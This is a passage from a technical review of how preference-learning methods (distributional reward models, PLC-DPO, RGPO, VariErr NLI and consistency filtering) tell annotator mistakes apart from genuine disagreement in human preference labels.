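A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so a response that half the readers love and half dislike can score the same as one that everyone finds mediocre. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution. One version predicts a mean and a spread for each response, and flags a pair as one annotators disagree on when the means are close relative to the spreads. It reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another predicts how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to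 get both the lowest and the highest. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

Those results are better than guessing but too weak to sort individual pairs reliably. The models also need several labels per pair for training, but once trained they can score pairs that have only one label.

Using an AI judge runs into the same difficulty. With the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and in 73.1 per cent of those on which they agreed. Several checks in earlier sections counted a label as wrong when GPT-4 or another model chose the other response, so some of those labels may come from people whose preferences differ from the judge's.

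### What PLC-DPO's weights show

PLC-DPO, which divides each pair's weight among clean, flipped and tied states according to its margin, offers a test on preference data with several labels per pair. *PLC-DPO* takes a policy trained on UltraFeedback and computes the weights on MultiPref without further training:

| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Mean "tied" weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
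| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The rows are in the expected order, but the differences between them are small. Even when most annotators called the pair a tie, about 90 per cent of the weight went to the clean and flipped states. The divided and mostly tied pairs both differ significantly from the unanimous pairs ($p < 10^{-15}$), but in groups this large even slight differences are significant. If the researchers used the same rank test as for their planted ties, an AUROC of about 0.55 for the divided pairs and about 0.57 for the mostly tied pairs would be enough to give that p-value.

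*PLC-DPO* reports pair-level results only for planted ties, pairs from UltraFeedback whose responses had equal scores. The "flipped" weight identified these ties better (AUROC 0.659) than the "tied" weight did (0.619). This makes sense because the label on an equal pair is arbitrary, so the policy will often contradict it. A high "flipped" weight can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that neither label would be right.

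Training with the tied state seems to help when many pairs are ties. When the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the training pairs with planted ties, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 68.5 per cent, up from 58.3 per cent without planted ties. RE-PO, which has no tied state, reached 51.6 per cent. The planted pairs were made to be ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how the method treats pairs on which people hold firm but opposite views.

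On unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, the "flipped" weight predicted when a separate reward model would prefer the rejected response, and it tended to be higher the stronger that preference was (a rank correlation of 0.56). The two models evidently assign low probability to the same labels. But UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, so this test contains no disagreement between people. On human labels, a reward model's preference for the rejected response would be weak evidence of a mistake, since such models also strongly prefer one response when people are divided.

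### A dataset that separates errors from valid variation

The most direct test comes from outside preference learning. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset in which annotators identify their own errors. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, and they could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all 1,933 explanations without being told who had written them. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it rejected their own explanation.

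This produced 878 distinct labels, of which 129 (14.7 per cent) were errors. The other 749 were valid, an average of 1.5 per item, which means many items have more than one acceptable answer.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then trained a small language model on all the labels and, after every epoch, recorded the probability it gave each label. They ranked the labels once by mean probability, lowest first (low probability means high loss), and once by how much the probability fluctuated. Average precision measures how close the errors are to the top of a ranking, and a random ranking scores 14.7.

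| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7 | 15 |
| Low mean probability | 22.8 | 24 |
| High fluctuation | 22.3 | 23 |
| GPT-4, given the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Few votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Few votes from the 4 annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Both training signals were better than random order at finding wrong labels, but about three quarters of the labels they ranked highest were valid. Roughly half of the top 100 were valid labels on items with several acceptable answers. Such labels probably make up about half of the whole dataset too, so the signals did little to separate them from errors.

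The signals were much more useful when combined with repeated labels. With four annotators, a label can only have one to four votes, so many labels tie. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used mean probability to break those ties, average precision rose from 40.8 to 50.4, the best result in the study. Breaking ties with fluctuation gave 50.0, and using the votes of the hundred crowd workers gave 49.8. Among labels that only one annotator chose, the training signals therefore help to distinguish mistakes from defensible minority answers. This may be because defensible answers, unlike mistakes, follow patterns that the model can learn from other items.

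A weakness of this definition of an error is that the annotators could see everyone's explanations in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because of a better argument rather than because they had made a mistake. According to one passage, for example, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The statement to be judged was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked this as a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it.

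The figures may not apply directly to preference pairs, because the items came from a collection already known for disagreement and each had three possible labels. The design would still work for preference pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses this dataset's first labels and later judgements to estimate how difficult an item is separately from how annotators differ. Nobody in the preference studies covered here re-asked annotators in this way and compared the results with each pair's loss.

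### Estimating which annotators are reliable

When a dataset identifies its annotators, a method can use how often each one agrees with the others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO):

1. The program converts every judgement into a vote for response A, for response B, or for a tie.
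2. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, and estimates how likely each annotator is to cast each vote given the truth.
3. It uses those estimates to compute the probable truth for each pair, then updates the estimates, and repeats until they settle.
4. It drops pairs whose most probable truth is a tie, and trains on the rest with more weight where reliable annotators agree.

The weight in the last step is $\tfrac12(1+\tanh s)$, with the scaling constant set to 1. The agreement score $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. If four annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one pair 0.59 and an evenly split pair 0.50. Divided pairs that pass the tie filter therefore get more than half the weight of unanimous ones.

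RGPO classified 29 per cent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent when every vote counted equally. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. Without the agreement weights it was 37.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the new labels and the removal of ties. Dropping the pairs annotators said they were least confident about instead gave 36.1 per cent.

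Huang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one true preference is a statistical device, and write that it isn't meant to force a single correct answer. The assumption still affects how the method treats an annotator who disagrees with the rest. Suppose three annotators like detailed answers, a fourth likes short ones, and length decides 40 per cent of the pairs. If the fourth agrees with the others on everything else, the method will estimate that she is right about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses on 80 per cent of the pairs and answers the rest correctly would get the same estimate. Checking which pairs she disagrees on would distinguish the two cases, but RGPO's estimates don't depend on the content of the responses.

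Reliability scores also vary with the method that produces them. RGPO gives MultiPref's 227 annotators an average of 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Cao and colleagues found that RE-PO scores most of the same people close to 1, with a tail of much lower scores. RGPO compares annotators with one another and allows ties, while RE-PO compares them with the policy being trained and allows only two labels. Some of RGPO's lowest scores are unstable because they belong to people who labelled very few pairs.

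RGPO's gains probably don't depend on finding unreliable people, either. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgement listed for every pair as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on. Each of these "annotators" may be a mixture of many people. RGPO still raised DPO's adjusted win rate on HelpSteer2 from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent, a slightly larger gain than on MultiPref. Most of the benefit may therefore come from removing pairs without a clear winner.

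How well annotator agreement measures reliability depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end have an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, so disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Tasks at the other end draw on people's beliefs and experience, so disagreement is information worth keeping. They warn that even these tasks produce some careless labels, and that high agreement doesn't prove that labels are valid. In one study, researchers defined television violence so strictly that annotators agreed closely, but the definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

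Kraus and Kroll give identifying sexist language as an example of a subjective task. *RA-DPO* (2026) applies preference training to this task. It uses the majority's verdict as the chosen response and includes a pair twice if at least five sixths of the annotators agree. This gives less influence to the cases where people's experience is most likely to differ.

### What a filter would remove

Filtering can remove acceptable answers as well as mistakes. A person asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a single winning response can hide others that people also accept. If most labels in a dataset favoured 1957, a label favouring 1963 would have a high loss, like the flipped spider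 pair.

Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one that most participants accepted.

The figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether the accepted responses reflect distinct cultural views, although some participants' written reasons do reflect such views. It does show that a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable to most people. Chua and colleagues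 tested choosing a single winner rather than filtering by loss, but a filter that removes labels for the less popular response would have a similar effect.

But some disagreement doesn't reflect a preference that a developer needs to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

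They distinguish four kinds of response. A person may have no opinion but answer anyway, form an opinion on the spot that is influenced by the wording, misread the task, or express a stable preference. Among 44 cases in which someone changed their rating of identical content by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as answers given without an opinion, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, 4 as misreadings and only 1 as a genuine preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

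In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, so the errors wouldn't simply cancel out in a large sample.

The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators partly because of the scale. It could also remove people who sincerely consider some of the requests harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues point out another limit of consistency. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both can apply their own reading consistently.

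They leave open whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model, and suggest repeating a small share of items to check how stable the answers are. A developer who screens by loss could ask annotators to label the flagged pairs again. Suppose annotators have stable preferences but slip at random 10 per cent of the time. On the second pass, they would change 90 per cent of the slips and 10 per cent of the other labels. If they changed 34 of 100 flagged labels, about 30 were slips, and the filter would have removed about 70 labels that the annotators meant.
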